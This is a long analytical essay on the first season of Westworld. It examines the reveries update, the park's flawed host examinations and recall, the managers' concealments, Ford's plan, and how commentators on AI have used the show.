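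Dolores may have been sincere when she said she would never hurt a living thing. But the question required her to predict her own behavior, and a host whose software has just changed may predict it badly, so even an honest host can give an interviewer a false answer.

Dolores may also have heard parts of the interview before. In the episode's first scene, an unseen man asks her several of the same questions, and Smythe suspects that he is Arnold and that the scene takes place more than thirty years earlier. This would not have mattered as long as the purge worked, but a host who remembers earlier interviews also remembers which answers got her sent back to the ranch.

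Stubbs could have used checks that did not depend on Dolores's honesty. Peter was in the same building and knew what he had whispered to her, but in Fandom's summary, Ford never asks him about it. The staff could have compared the two accounts. They could also have looked for signs that Dolores had been reading purged memories, much as Elsie later checks Walter's history.

The programmer working with Stubbs worries that the trauma with Peter may have affected Dolores's core programming. "Not good old Dolores," Stubbs replies, pointing to her many repairs, but new parts are no evidence about her memories. His confidence is also odd because the day before, on the way to investigate the alarm below, he had compared hosts to children who "all rebel eventually."

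Before Dolores leaves, the programmer reports that the wipe is complete. The park ends its examination by relying again on the purge, the safeguard that Ford's gestures bypassed.

### The fly

The next morning, on the porch, a fly lands on Dolores's neck and she kills it. The episode cuts between her answers to Stubbs and her return to the ranch, so viewers hear her assure him that she would never hurt a living thing before they see her kill the fly.

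Flies matter here because, as Smythe notes, viewers are led to believe that they are the only real animals in the park. Every other creature a host might hurt is a machine or a paying guest. A host that works as designed ignores flies, as Dolores did in the opening scene. The staff could therefore use a fly as an easy test of behavior that could catch a host who sincerely misjudged herself. The test would have been less reliable with a host who knew that someone was watching, since she could put up with the fly until they left.

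The Week reads the swat as a symbol of Dolores's growing capacity for violence. The swat is also direct evidence that her answer to Stubbs was wrong. It doesn't establish that she lied, or that the update changed her, since nobody confirms that she received it. Killing a fly is also far less serious than killing a guest. But Bernard had used a fly to assure Theresa that Pickett was harmless, and Dolores failed to meet that informal standard within a day of being cleared.

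In the second episode, according to *Chestnut (Westworld)*, Elsie doubts the decision to send Dolores back, and Bernard answers that she shows no abnormal behavior.

### Ford's new storyline

Behavior kept checking the hosts. In the third episode, a speaker in Mode's table, evidently Theresa, asks Bernard why his people are "still pulling hosts for follow-up." Continued monitoring was a good idea because some faults take longer than a night to appear, but by then Ford had made it much harder.

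In the second episode, Ford rejects Sizemore's new storyline as shallow thrills and announces his own, about a killer named Wyatt who claims to hear the voice of God. Ford writes Wyatt into Teddy's past. According to The Week, the new story disrupts so many others that the engineers struggle to tell accidentally broken loops from truly erratic behavior.

Suppose that on an ordinary day five hosts wander from their loops for harmless reasons and three because something is wrong with them. The staff examine eight hosts and find three faults. If a new storyline takes another 200 hosts off their usual loops, the same three faults are among 208 hosts. The staff must examine 26 times as many hosts to find them, and after fifty harmless cases in a row they are likely to start clearing hosts without examining them properly.

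A woodcutter who has left his loop does attract attention. Elsie and Stubbs track him down, and he wakes when he should be inactive and smashes in his own skull. The Week suggests that his behavior may be a distorted form of the rule against harming guests, or that he may be destroying his own mind to keep the engineers from finding out what has changed in it. The story never establishes whether he had the update or whether it caused his breakdown. If both were true, the visible failure rate would rise to four in 200, or 2%.

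Ford introduced a new storyline across much of the park while Behavior was still following up on his last addition, the reveries. Engineers chasing an unexplained fault usually stop making other changes until they find it. If they can't stop, they at least keep a list of the planned changes so that they can set aside any oddities those changes are expected to cause.

His story also provided an innocent explanation for one of the most alarming symptoms, hosts who kept going despite severe wounds. Wyatt's followers look like mutilated corpses tied to trees until they get up and attack, and the other characters say that pain does not slow them. When Walter walked around the cantina with bullet holes in his chest, the staff could see at once that something was wrong, but by the third episode a host with wounds like his might have been following the script.

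## What the park's managers concealed

Ford's new storyline made the hosts' symptoms harder to see, whatever he intended. The park's managers had already been deliberately hiding things from one another since the night of Walter's rampage.

### Bernard's silence

At the cantina, Theresa tells Bernard to inform Ford about the faulty update. She believes Bernard wrote the bad code. According to Fandom, Bernard has told nobody that the most likely cause is Ford's unofficial addition, and he doesn't correct her. When he finds Ford later, Ford already knows the mistake is his. Ford teases Bernard for taking so long to find it and is amused that Bernard won't say whose it was.

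Loyalty would explain this, since Bernard admires Ford and has told him the reveries are beautiful. But Bernard is also a host that Ford built and can command, and Smythe points out that Ford spies on Theresa through Bernard. Viewers can't tell how much of Bernard's silence was his own decision. Either way, Theresa should have been questioning Ford. Bernard could identify the code that had failed, but Ford knew why he had connected a gesture to purged memories and whether he had changed anything else.

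In the third episode, according to Showbiz Junkies, Theresa tells Bernard that if there is still a problem with the hosts, he needs to tell her now. Soon after, Elsie shows him what she has found in Walter's history. He dismisses it and sends her after a stray host. He does take part of her discovery seriously, but he reports it to Ford rather than Theresa. By the seventh episode, Theresa has learned some other way that Bernard's technicians were worried about hosts acting on grudges, and she uses this against him.

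### The early raid

Sizemore had planned Hector's raid on the saloon for the following week. To hide the recall from the guests, he brings the raid forward and makes it twice as bloody. With hosts lying dead all over Sweetwater, the staff can collect them without anyone asking why. Elsie walks through the town in period costume, puts the weeping Dolores to sleep and reports that the staff have all the recalled hosts.

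The guests suspect nothing. Craig and Lori, the first guests to see an updated host fail, had ridden away from Sheriff Pickett's seizure and are in town for the raid. Craig shoots Hector in the neck just as Hector begins a speech that Sizemore is very proud of, and the couple then pose for a photograph with the corpse. The park has managed to satisfy them despite the seizure they saw.

But the raid spoiled the examination that followed. The staff were looking for hosts disturbed by memories of violence, and they had just given the hosts more of those memories. Fandom's list of the episode's deaths suggests that about nineteen hosts died in the attack. Dolores came to her interview with Teddy's blood still on her face. If a host seemed upset, an examiner could not easily tell whether an old memory or that day's shooting had caused it.

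The park had a quieter way to remove hosts. In the seventh episode, technicians freeze the hosts in the saloon and carry one away in daylight while guests are busy upstairs. Doing this 200 times would have been slow and risky, so the raid was a reasonable choice if secrecy mattered most. But the raid, like the overbooking story in Crichton's film, kept the guests from knowing that anything was wrong. The 1,400 guests spent all day with the hosts, and nobody asked them to report odd behavior.

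### The missing partner

While he was killing, Walter spoke to someone he called "Arnold." Romper recounts that Bernard has to ask Ford who Arnold was. Ford tells him that Arnold was his partner and, in GamesRadar+'s summary, died in mysterious circumstances while trying to create artificial intelligence in the early hosts. Bernard later tells Theresa that Ford's partner wrote half the code the park was founded on. Bernard, the head of Behavior, was therefore responsible for software whose co-author he had never heard of, which is hard to explain unless Ford, at least, had wanted Arnold forgotten.

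If Elsie had been able to look up Arnold when she came across his name, she would have learned that he wanted the hosts to be conscious, and she could have asked whether any of his code was still running. Without that history, the name sounded like nonsense from a broken machine. According to IMDb, once Bernard hears that several hosts have used the name, he tells Ford that they may have misdiagnosed the fault. Wherever I Look's review of the third episode adds that he now thinks the rollback treats only a symptom. The reveries might only have exposed something much older in the hosts.

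Ford also deceived Bernard during this explanation by handing him a photograph that gave him a false idea of what Arnold looked like. Business Insider's *A small moment in the latest 'Westworld' episode* describes the result, which comes three episodes later. Bernard finds a house in the park where Ford keeps unregistered hosts modeled on his own family, meets the man from the photograph and asks, "Are you Arnold?" The man is a copy of Ford's father. Arnold looked exactly like Bernard, so a photograph of the real Arnold would have raised questions about Bernard too.

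The official story that Arnold had died in an accident did more direct damage. When Stubbs sent "good old Dolores" back to her ranch, he presumably did not know that she had killed one of the park's founders.

### The stray and the smuggled data

Theresa was also smuggling data out of the park for Hale and the rest of the board. The park held the only copy of thirty-five years of data because Ford had never allowed an outside backup. Gary Varner, reviewing the seventh episode for Mind Matters, explains that the board planned to get rid of Ford and feared he would wipe the data out of spite. The board had no safe way to test whether Ford would destroy his work, though Frame Rated doubts he would have.

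In Smythe's transcription, Hale bluntly tells Theresa, "Our interest in this place is entirely in the intellectual property." Hale means what she calls a little research project, which turns out in the second season to be an attempt at immortality, according to GameSpot's *Westworld Season 2, Episode 7*.

The woodcutter who left his loop in the third episode was carrying Theresa's transmitter. He was supposed to reach high ground and send the data to a satellite. Elsie and Stubbs, who knew nothing of this, tracked him as a malfunctioning host. His absence had left the other hosts at his camp stuck in a loop, so they looked faulty too. Theresa, who headed the department that investigated strange behavior, had caused some of it herself and could not explain it without confessing. The errand doesn't explain why the woodcutter smashed his own skull in front of witnesses, since nobody had reason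 to program him to do that.

Elsie keeps looking, and in the sixth episode she traces the smuggling to Theresa. As Criminal Element recounts, Bernard has gone to Theresa's house that evening to tell her about Ford's secret hosts, but Elsie calls before he can say much, and he leaves. The next day Theresa asks whether there was something he wanted to tell her, and he curtly says no. Each now knows something the park badly needs to investigate, but Bernard has good reason not to trust Theresa with his discovery, and she can't tell him about the smuggling.

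Elsie then disappears. A technician tells Bernard that, according to the system, she has started her leave. In the eighth episode, Bernard briefly remembers grabbing her, and Gizmodo takes this as a heavy hint that he killed her on Ford's orders. The leave entry helps to hide her disappearance. Bernard had tried to call her and searched the park for her by GPS, without success. But after Ford erases some of his memories, Bernard tells Stubbs, whose messages she hasn't answered, that she is probably just enjoying her vacation.

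### The Clementine demonstration

After the woodcutter fails, Hale gives Theresa another chance. Hale wants a demonstration of how dangerous Ford's creations can be, and says the gods require "a blood sacrifice."

Westworld Wiki's *Trompe L'Oeil* gives the fullest account of this scene. Hale and Theresa gather Ford, Bernard, Stubbs and others outside a glass-walled room where Clementine sits. Theresa explains that her team found the update faulty because of the last-minute reveries and has rolled back every host except Clementine. A technician brings Clementine online, she greets him with her usual line for customers, and he beats her savagely. She begs the people behind the glass for help. Theresa, plainly uncomfortable, has Stubbs freeze them both.

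She then reveals that the technician is a host whose code makes him appear human to other hosts, so the ban on harming people should protect him. The staff wipe Clementine's memory and restart the scene. This time she attacks before he can hit her, dislocates his shoulder and slams his head against the glass until he drops. She touches her bleeding lip, much as she did when Bernard first showed Elsie a reverie. Stubbs orders her to freeze, but she walks towards him and he shoots her.

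Theresa says data left over from failed wipes had overloaded the hosts' decision-making until they could override their most basic rules. Bernard asks whether she means the hosts are acting on grudges, and she says yes.

Recaps disagree about which software Clementine was running. The Mary Sue's *Long-Suspected Secrets Got Revealed In Westworld's "Trompe L'Oeil"* says it was a build from before the update, and TVmaze says that Theresa's team had returned her to her "previous update." The Wiki's version fits Theresa's argument better, because violence from a host without the reveries would not be evidence against them. The other recaps may have misunderstood a line about undoing Clementine's rollback.

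The experiment was cleverly designed. The same host meets the same man twice with a memory wipe in between, so if the wipe works, she should behave the same way both times. Theresa also needed to test a host without the reveries. If that host had fought back too, the reveries could not have been the cause. The park was full of hosts without them, but she showed her audience a single case that her own team had prepared.

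Frame Rated's reviewer found the demonstration convincing while watching, but Bernard tells Theresa afterwards that it was a sham, with glaring signs of human intervention in Clementine's code. Gizmodo's recap accepts his account but warns that he is an unreliable narrator, which is fair, since he is a host under Ford's control. Ford later calls the demonstration a hoax too, though he had a strong motive to. The best evidence against it is Hale's conversation with Theresa, in which Hale chooses the conclusion before anyone has run the test.

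Yet Bernard also tells Theresa that she is essentially right. He thinks the hosts can depart from their programming because they remember earlier loops, and that they are on the verge of "some kind of change." Elsie's findings about Walter support him. Theresa had real evidence that hosts remembered injuries and took revenge on other hosts, but none that they would take revenge on people. Walter had not attacked the two guests in the cantina. She and Hale faked the evidence that hosts would harm people, which was the part of their case that mattered most to the guests' safety.

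The demonstration also destroys evidence. Sylvester drills into Clementine's brain while Theresa supervises. If Theresa's team really has rolled back every other host, Clementine was the last one in which anyone could have studied the reveries in operation.

### Bernard's dismissal

Theresa accuses Bernard of releasing the code without vetting it properly. She says that either he didn't write it or he has become so sloppy that he is endangering the guests. Hale says the park will have to rebuild the hosts from scratch. She asks Bernard whether he has anything to share about who was responsible for the reveries. He doesn't mention Ford, and she fires him. Bernard looks to Ford, who could save him by speaking up but stays silent.

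Varner thinks the scheme makes little sense and that firing Bernard achieves nothing. He also mentions that Hale may have wanted Bernard to turn on Ford, and her question fits that well. The board could not easily dismiss the park's creator, but a senior engineer's statement that Ford had slipped untested code into a release would have helped. Bernard had protected Ford since the night of the recall, and he continued to do so even when it meant losing his job.

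The charge against Bernard was partly true. Somebody had released untested code, and as head of Behavior he should have stopped it. But after his dismissal, the official explanation for the fault was one manager's carelessness, and the person who had added the code still ran the park.

### Theresa's death and the false accident

That evening Bernard takes Theresa to the house where he found Ford's unregistered hosts. The house appears on none of the park's surveys, because hosts carry out most of them and can't see it. In a laboratory below the house, Theresa finds plans for a host with Bernard's face. Bernard says they don't look like anything to him. Ford comes in, says the board likes to test him from time to time, and repeats Hale's phrase about a blood sacrifice. He then orders Bernard to kill Theresa, which he does by smashing her head against a wall.

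According to the Wiki, she is the first human the series shows being killed by a host. Hale had just faked evidence that a software fault could make hosts kill, but this host killed because a man told him to. An honest investigation would have uncovered a danger that neither the recall nor the demonstration had addressed.

Ford makes sure there is no such investigation. Bernard deletes the records showing where Theresa had been and that he was with her, and he destroys the notes she had written him. Someone leaves her body where the woodcutter died, with a transmitter beside it. The official account is that she fell while trying to send out more data. The lie is convincing because she really had been smuggling data. The board cannot object without explaining who had asked her to do it.

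Gameranx points out that the transmitter also discredited Theresa's judgment of Bernard, which let Ford give him his job back. Smythe notes that when Hale stands over the body and raises her concerns about the updates, Ford answers that QA staged the Clementine incident and that he will limit the department's powers. He was right about the hoax, but it was no reason to stop worrying about the reveries. Without the faked evidence, the park still had the evidence from before, including the cases of Walter and Peter.

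Ford then erases Bernard's memories of the killing and of his affair with Theresa. When Stubbs offers sympathy, Bernard sincerely denies the affair. He would have passed an interview like the one Stubbs gave Dolores, because he would have believed his false answers. Stubbs knows about the affair and is puzzled, but he doesn't pursue it. Hale passes on the story of an accident to the Man in Black, a fellow board member. According to Time, he doesn't believe it. Bernard gets his memories back only in the ninth episode, by having Clementine hold a gun on Ford, as International Business Times' *'Westworld' Spoilers* recounts.

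By then most of the staff's knowledge of the fault was gone. Elsie, who had found the pattern in Walter's killings, was missing, and Theresa, who had heard Bernard's theory, was dead. Hale had gone to cold storage for a host to carry the data out and picked Peter. The staff had learned the most about the reveries from his breakdown. She loaded thirty-five years of data into his head and had Sizemore write a personality to fit in the remaining space.

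### Profit and safety

The simplest explanation, that Delos put profit before safety, accounts for only part of the concealment. It fits the early raid very well, as well as Hale, who cares about the data and not the hosts. But it poorly explains Bernard's silence, which earned the company nothing, and it doesn't explain Ford, who hid more than anyone. Ford tells Theresa that he only wanted to tell his stories. Later in the season he turns out to have a larger aim, but that isn't money either.

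The theory also wrongly predicts that a company protecting its profits would play down a fault in its product. Theresa instead ordered an expensive recall, and Hale later exaggerated the fault and proposed rebuilding every host. In the last episode, according to Westworld Wiki, Hale tells Ford that the hosts will be simplified, which might have made the park safer. Ford was the one who insisted there was no cause for alarm. Hale may well have had the company's long-term profits in mind, but at that point they were a reason to exaggerate the danger.

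This made the park's records much harder to correct than ordinary corporate secrecy would have. If a company always hides half its faults, an outsider who knows this can double the reported number. But each of the park's managers had a different reason to alter the records. After the eighth episode, the records listed a data smuggler's courier as a malfunctioning host, a staged attack as a test, and a murder as a fall.

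## Whether the update was an accident

Ford never denies that his code caused the first breakdowns. When Bernard comes to him about the fault in the first episode, Ford himself uses the word "mistake", and Katherine, who recapped the episode for Fetchland, notes how quickly he says it. He isn't embarrassed, and tells Bernard that evolution made every thinking creature on earth out of mistakes and that Bernard is the product of a great many. The remark is stranger on a second viewing, when the viewer knows that Bernard is a machine Ford designed.

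Ford's comparison to evolution leaves out natural selection. Copying errors in genes change animals at random, and most of the changes are useless or harmful. A species adapts only because animals with the harmful ones leave fewer offspring. In the park, the staff do the selecting when they retire hosts who break down in front of them, like Peter, and send back the ones who give the right answers. A recall like that would tend to keep any host who could recover her memories and hide it. This follows from Ford's comparison, though nothing in the season suggests that he planned it.

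After the first episode, Frame Rated's reviewer asked whether a bored Ford had made the "mistake" on purpose to push his robots into sentience. The finale strongly supports this idea, although Ford never says outright why he added the gestures.

### Arnold's update

Shortly before his death, Ford takes Dolores to a laboratory under a church and tells her how she once came close to consciousness. Arnold had built a maze to test her, and she eventually solved it. In Smythe's transcription, Ford says, "The key was a simple update that he made to you, called the reveries."

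After that update, Arnold decided that Dolores was alive. The season never shows whether Ford later reused Arnold's code or wrote his own version. Either way, Ford knew Arnold believed the first update had made her alive.

Arnold had lost his young son, Charlie, and Ford connects that grief with Arnold's wish to create a new kind of living being. Culturess's *Westworld Recap* (2016) explains that after Arnold failed to talk Ford out of opening the park, he decided to destroy it rather than return Dolores to her original state. He merged her with Wyatt, a killer he and Ford had been writing for the park, and told her to shoot the other hosts with Teddy's help. Then he had her kill him too, so that Ford could not simply undo the damage. She shot Teddy and finally herself. The plan almost worked, and Ford was able to keep the park going only because a new investor, William, put money into it.

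The first reveries preceded a massacre but did not cause it. Arnold ordered the killings and added a murderer's character to Dolores so that she could carry them out.

Arnold may also have been wrong that Dolores was conscious. In the graveyard scene, he asks her whether she understands what the center of the maze represents, and she apologizes and says she doesn't. He tells her she is close, and a moment later that she is alive. Smythe thinks she becomes conscious only thirty-five years later, just before she kills Ford. Ford's account is inconsistent. According to Westworld Wiki, he first says he had believed the hosts were not conscious, and then that he could not admit they were, because he would have had to give up the park.

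### The pyramid and the maze

In the third episode, in lines quoted on IMDb, Ford describes Arnold's theory of consciousness. Arnold pictured a pyramid of "memory, improvisation, self-interest". When Bernard asks what was at the top, Ford says that Arnold never got there but had a notion of what it might be, taken from the bicameral mind, a hypothesis of the psychologist Julian Jaynes.

Jaynes proposed that people in early civilizations did not experience their thoughts as their own. One part of the mind gave instructions and another heard them as the voice of a god. People became conscious, in his sense, when they recognized the voice as theirs. The opening paragraph of his book, quoted in Random Nerds' *Westworld, and "The Bicameral Mind"*, includes the phrase "unshowable reveries". The update may be named after this phrase, but Debussy's piano piece "Reverie", which plays at Arnold's death,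 is just as likely a source.

Bernard objects that scholars have debunked the hypothesis. Ford replies that it may still be a usable blueprint for an artificial mind even if it failed to explain the human one. His answer is reasonable. Smythe, for instance, doubts Jaynes because hearing voices would have required language, and he thinks consciousness must have come before language. But Arnold could give his hosts language on the first day and choose what they heard. The early hosts received some of their programming as an inner voice. Arnold hoped that each host's own voice would eventually replace it, but in some hosts the voices only produced madness.

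Arnold later gave up the pyramid. He tells Dolores that she never climbed it, and that he came to think of consciousness as a journey inward, like a toy maze that belonged to his son. Each choice could take her closer to the center or send her "spiraling to the edges", to madness. A programmer could hope to complete a pyramid by adding one layer after another, but a maze leaves more to the host, who makes her own choices and can get lost.

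Memory is essential to both designs. Suppose the maze has twenty turnings and a host can learn two a day. She reaches the center in ten days if she keeps her memories, but if the park purges them every night, she could spend thirty years relearning the same two turnings. This may be why such a small update mattered so much. The hosts could already improvise within limits and had drives of their own, such as Peter's wish to protect his daughter, but the purge kept them from building on these.

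Dolores finishes the maze in the finale. She is alone in the laboratory, but she sees Arnold in the chair opposite and hears him ask whose voice she has been listening to. Halfway through the question his voice becomes Ford's, and then her own. When she looks again, she is facing herself. The scene acts out Jaynes's hypothesis neatly, but Digital Trends complains that Dolores becomes a person "simply by acknowledging that she has a self". The complaint is fair, because the scene shows what the change is like for her but doesn't explain what in her software produced it.

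### Why Ford adds suffering

Ford tells Bernard that Arnold did not know how to save the hosts, but that he, Ford, does. After Arnold's death, Ford came to believe that the key was suffering, the pain of finding that the world is not as one wants it to be. A contented host would have little reason to wonder whether her world could be different.

Favard observes that memory in *Westworld* usually comes with accumulated pain, and that several characters treat grief as all they have left of the people they loved. When Maeve asks Bernard to remove her memories of her daughter, he says he can't, because they are too fundamental to her.

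Ford has a second use for suffering. The reviewer in Mind Matters (2023) takes him to mean that the hosts needed misery and time more to understand their enemy than to become conscious. This fits Ford's claim to Bernard in the ninth episode that people have destroyed every species that threatened them and would do the same to free hosts. A host could become conscious without knowing this, but she might not survive for long.

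The theory is a weak explanation of waking. Nearly all the park's hosts suffer, and many die over and over. Yet Bernard tells Maeve that only "a handful of hosts over the years" have woken, and that most of them went insane. Suffering might be necessary, but something else must separate the few who woke from the rest. Bernard's remark also shows that hosts could wake without Ford's recent update.

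The theory is also convenient for Ford, because it recasts the three decades in which he let guests rape and kill the hosts as preparation for their freedom.

### Ford's plan

In the laboratory, Ford quotes Robert Oppenheimer's remark that a man whose mistakes take ten years to correct must be quite a man, and says his own have taken thirty-five. "Mistake" referred to the reveries in the first episode, but here it refers to what Ford did after Arnold's death, and the reveries now look like part of the correction.

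Ford prepares thoroughly. He has Bernard leave the gun that killed Arnold where Dolores will find it. He invites the board to a gala for his new storyline, and that same evening the control room loses power and locks its staff inside. When Sizemore goes to cold storage to fetch Peter, the retired hosts have all gone and are walking out of the trees towards the party.

Ford tells the guests that he has written a story for a new people, about the choices they will have to make. He says that the story opens in wartime with a killing, "this time by choice", and that its villain is Wyatt. Dolores walks up behind him and shoots him in the head.

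The season never establishes when Ford adopted Arnold's aim. Bernard accuses him of having reset hosts whenever they showed signs of consciousness, and Ford answers that they needed time. He might have planned the revolt for decades, or decided on it late, when the board was about to take the park from him. In *Art of Darkness*, a 2017 interview for *emmy* magazine, Nolan told Farmer that Ford has been the one guiding the hosts towards an awakening "in the present tense", which doesn't settle what Ford intended in earlier years.

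### Maeve's escape

Maeve's rebellion seems to be her own until the finale, when Sylvester discovers that somebody using the name Arnold has altered her far more than he and Felix did. One of the changes lets her wake herself from sleep mode, which settles the technicians' old argument about whether Felix had put her to sleep properly.

Maeve takes the question to Bernard, who finds a complete storyline in her code. Favard lists some of the steps on Bernard's tablet: "COERCE", "RECRUIT" and finally "MAINLAND INFILTRATION". Maeve had bullied the technicians, gathered allies and headed for the train, just as somebody had scripted. She refuses to believe Bernard and carries on with the escape.

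Arnold had been dead for thirty-five years, so somebody else was using his name. Bernard thinks that Arnold is somehow still at work in the park and fighting Ford, but Ford denies it. Ford is by far the most likely author. He had the access and the skill, and anyone who checked the log would have gone looking for Arnold, whom the park had removed from its history. Stolworthy (2017), in *Westworld showrunners confirm little-known fact about season 1 finale*, treats the storyline as Ford's without qualification, although no scene shows Ford writing it.

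Felix gives Maeve a note with her daughter's location in the park, but she tells him the girl was never really her daughter and boards the train. On board, she sees a mother and child sitting nearby, and she gets off just before the train leaves.

On a podcast quoted by Kotaku Australia, Nolan and Joy call Maeve's choice to leave the train "the first real decision" she has made all season, because she refuses to follow her script. Nolan adds that the crew filmed hosts with a steady camera while they were following their scripts and saved the hand-held camera for moments of free will. He told Farmer that the first hand-held shot was of Maeve making this decision.

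A skeptical viewer could still object that Maeve's return was scripted. Favard notes that the tablet displays nothing after the infiltration of the mainland, so nobody in the story can check whether a later line read "return for daughter". The park also wrote her love for the girl. But people don't choose their first attachments either, and Maeve went back even though the step Bernard had read to her was to leave.

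### Causes, host by host

The table separates what the update can explain from what somebody arranged.

| Host | What the reveries explain | What somebody arranged | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clementine | Touching her lip, as Ford intended | Her attack in the QA demonstration, if Bernard is right about her code | Whether memory played any part in the attack |
| Sheriff Pickett | Possibly his seizure | Nothing known | Whether it was an old fault |
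| Walter | His revenge on hosts that had killed him | Nothing known | Why he spoke to Arnold |
| Peter | His former roles and his fear for Dolores | The data that Hale later stored in his head | Whether somebody planted the photograph |
| Teddy | Possibly rubbing his old wound | His history with Wyatt, which Ford wrote | Whether he had the update |
| Dolores | Possibly her memories of earlier loops | Arnold's reveries, her merger with Wyatt, and the gun | Whether she had Ford's update, and whether she could have refused to shoot him |
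| Maeve | Possibly her memories of her daughter | Waking in the laboratory, recruiting allies and escaping | Who used Arnold's name, and whether she had the update |
| Hosts from cold storage | Nothing known | Their arrival at the gala | Whether any of them chose to attack |

The reveries explain much of the odd behavior in the early episodes but very little of the violence against people. Bernard killed Theresa because Ford ordered him to, and Maeve could cut Sylvester's throat because, according to Digital Trends, Felix had removed the code that stopped her from harming humans.

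The violence at the gala is even harder to blame on recovered memories. VoegelinView's *Westworld Season 1* points out that the hosts' guns normally have no real effect on guests. But when Clementine shoots William, now the old Man in Black, the bullet wounds him. Remembering being shot may make a host want to shoot back, but it can't make her bullets dangerous. Somebody must have changed the weapons or switched off whatever made them safe.

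Not all the attackers were newly awakened either, and many were probably following instructions. In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* (2016), Joy says that the hosts from cold storage had been retired with a drill up the nose and "certainly aren't as immediately present as Dolores".

### An accident

The best evidence for an accident is that the first breakdowns worked against Ford. If he was quietly preparing a revolt and controlled what the update did, he would presumably have avoided failures that led to a recall, put QA on alert and gave the board an excuse to attack his work. He also lost one of his updated hosts when Peter broke down.

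But Ford can't have thought he was adding harmless gestures. He had seen Arnold's update and knew what Arnold believed it had done to Dolores. Releasing another under the same name, late and apparently without review, would have been an extraordinary lapse for someone who remembered the first so well.

It is more plausible that only some of the update's effects were accidental. Ford could have meant the hosts to remember without knowing what each of them would do about it. Programmers are often surprised by an effect of a change they made on purpose. Walter's revenge and the sheriff's seizure would then be accidents. This would also explain Ford's calm when Bernard brings him the bad news, since he would have expected something to happen without knowing what.

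### Sabotage

From the company's point of view, Ford looks like a saboteur. He used his trusted position to put a hidden change into a release, let Bernard take the blame, and arranged for the board to be at the gala when the shooting started. He also had a motive, since the board was forcing him out.

This describes what Ford did to Delos quite well, but it doesn't explain why he used the reveries to do it. He could already make a host kill someone by telling it to, as he did with Bernard. If he wanted only to murder the board, he could have sent armed hosts from cold storage to the party without restoring any memories. The reveries were a poor weapon because they were slow and unpredictable, and they nearly exposed him.

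A saboteur would also normally try to survive. Ford stands on the stage with his back to Dolores after leaving her the gun.

### A choice that nobody wrote

If Ford wanted the hosts to act for themselves, both the reveries and his death make more sense. Ordering a host to shoot him would have left her no choice, so the most he could do was give her memories, a reason and an opportunity. The Week's *Westworld finale recap* describes his remarks about the gun as "less a command than a suggestion". Refinery29's *westworld season 1 finale episode 10 recap* (2016) goes further, saying of the reveries, "They were the key." Ford does use the word "key" in the laboratory, but he is talking about Arnold's update. The claim that Ford's update had the same purpose is an inference, though a strong one.

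At the gala, Dolores kills one of her makers the same way she killed Arnold, by shooting him in the back of the head with the same gun. Arnold told her to kill him, but nobody tells her to do it this time, so the decision seems to be hers.

But Ford arranged almost everything else. He repaired Dolores, brought back her memory of killing Arnold, and pointed out the gun and her blue dress before he left. Arnold had merged her with a killer named Wyatt, who may still have been part of her. GamesRadar's *The Westworld showrunners reveal which Host showed free will first* adds that the same Debussy piece plays when Arnold and Ford die. As Dolores approaches Ford, Bernard whispers the line about violent delights that Arnold spoke before she shot him. Westworld Wiki calls the line a voice command in Arnold's scene, and Smythe notices that her eyelids flicker just after she hears it. At the gala,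 Bernard is standing in the crowd, and she may not hear him. Even so, with this many possible prompts, the killing is poor evidence of a free choice.

Nolan answered this objection soon after the finale, in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q*. He distinguished between dictating someone's actions and understanding them. Dolores's decision to kill Ford is a choice, he said, but one that Ford "could understand was going to happen, on some level". The distinction is sound. Someone who has eaten with a friend for twenty years may know that she will order the fish, but she still orders it herself. However, the friend could have ordered something else, and viewers never learn whether Dolores could have put the gun down.

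The following spring, Nolan and Joy were more guarded. Gizmodo reports that at PaleyFest, a television festival, they would not confirm that Dolores had exercised free will when she shot Ford. Favard finds it unclear whether she acted freely or was still controlled by Ford or by something Arnold had left in her code.

Ford's beliefs are another obstacle. In the eighth episode, he tells Bernard that consciousness does not exist and that no threshold separates people from hosts. It would be odd for him to die for an awakening he considered imaginary. He may have been lying to Bernard, as he often did. Or he may have cared less about what the hosts felt than about whether they could decide things for themselves, which he could think possible without believing in consciousness.

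The creators confirm that Ford had a plan but don't say what it was for. In an HBO featurette quoted in ComicBook.com's *Westworld: Watch Showrunners And Cast Discuss Season Finale*, Nolan says that the chaos after the finale is part of what Ford "has been planning all along". Joy calls Ford "a bit of a sphinx", and Nolan leaves open until the second season whether Ford meant to let the hosts escape or simply to teach the guests a lesson.

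The evidence suggests that Ford made the update deliberately but could only partly foresee its effects. He almost certainly meant to give the hosts their memories back, and he probably hoped that they would do something he had not written. Dolores's shot is a doubtful example of this, because he had prepared her so carefully for it. Maeve's return is a better example, since her script told her to leave. The episode shows her getting off the train while Ford is still giving his speech, so he probably died without knowing that she had.

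## How writers on AI have used the reveries

Writers who connect *Westworld* with real AI have mostly ignored the release of the update, the weak testing and the recall. When they mention the reveries at all, they usually ask how memory relates to consciousness.

### Reviews of the first season

Michael Szollosy, a research fellow at Sheffield Robotics, wrote *The new Westworld* (2016) for Robohub when only three episodes had aired. He starts with the opening scene, in which an unseen man asks Dolores whether she has ever questioned the nature of her reality. Descartes argued that he could not doubt his own existence, because doubting proved that he existed. By that standard, Dolores would show that she was self-aware if she questioned her reality.

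Szollosy writes that if the reveries are "genuine moments of creativity", they give another reason to think the hosts are coming alive. He takes this idea from thinkers such as the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who held that people come alive when they act spontaneously rather than comply with others. But Szollosy uses "reveries" loosely, for moments such as falling in love or appreciating beauty. The gestures Ford added are a poor example of spontaneity, since his code selects the movement when Clementine touches her lip. Peter is a better example because he uses a cult leader's lines against his makers.

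The experts in Inverse's *How Do We Get to 'Westworld?'*, written when the series was new, were more interested in how a machine might use its memories. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that a computer can easily store a trillion phone numbers, but that no system at the time came close to the way one thing reminds a person of another. The gesture code does something like this when it picks a record to suit an idle moment. The article doesn't make this connection or mention Ford's update, and it attributes the returning memories to "some bugs".

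Stephan Bugaj, who designed robot personalities at Hanson Robotics, told Inverse that the hosts learn, form opinions about themselves and the world, and act on them, "and that's being sentient." If "sentient" means having feelings, this is a very low standard. A chess program can learn from its games, rate a position and choose a move, but few people think it feels anything.

In *Westworld and Consciousness* (2016), published the day after the finale, the neurologist Steven Novella highlights the idea that the hosts needed memory but also an inner voice, which was the last thing they lacked. He thinks this is a fair metaphor for human sentience, which he regards, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, as the brain endlessly talking to itself. On this view, Ford's gestures could give a host something to talk to herself about, but couldn't make her start talking. Novella also notes that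 hosts sometimes mistake a memory for the present, which he considers a handicap.

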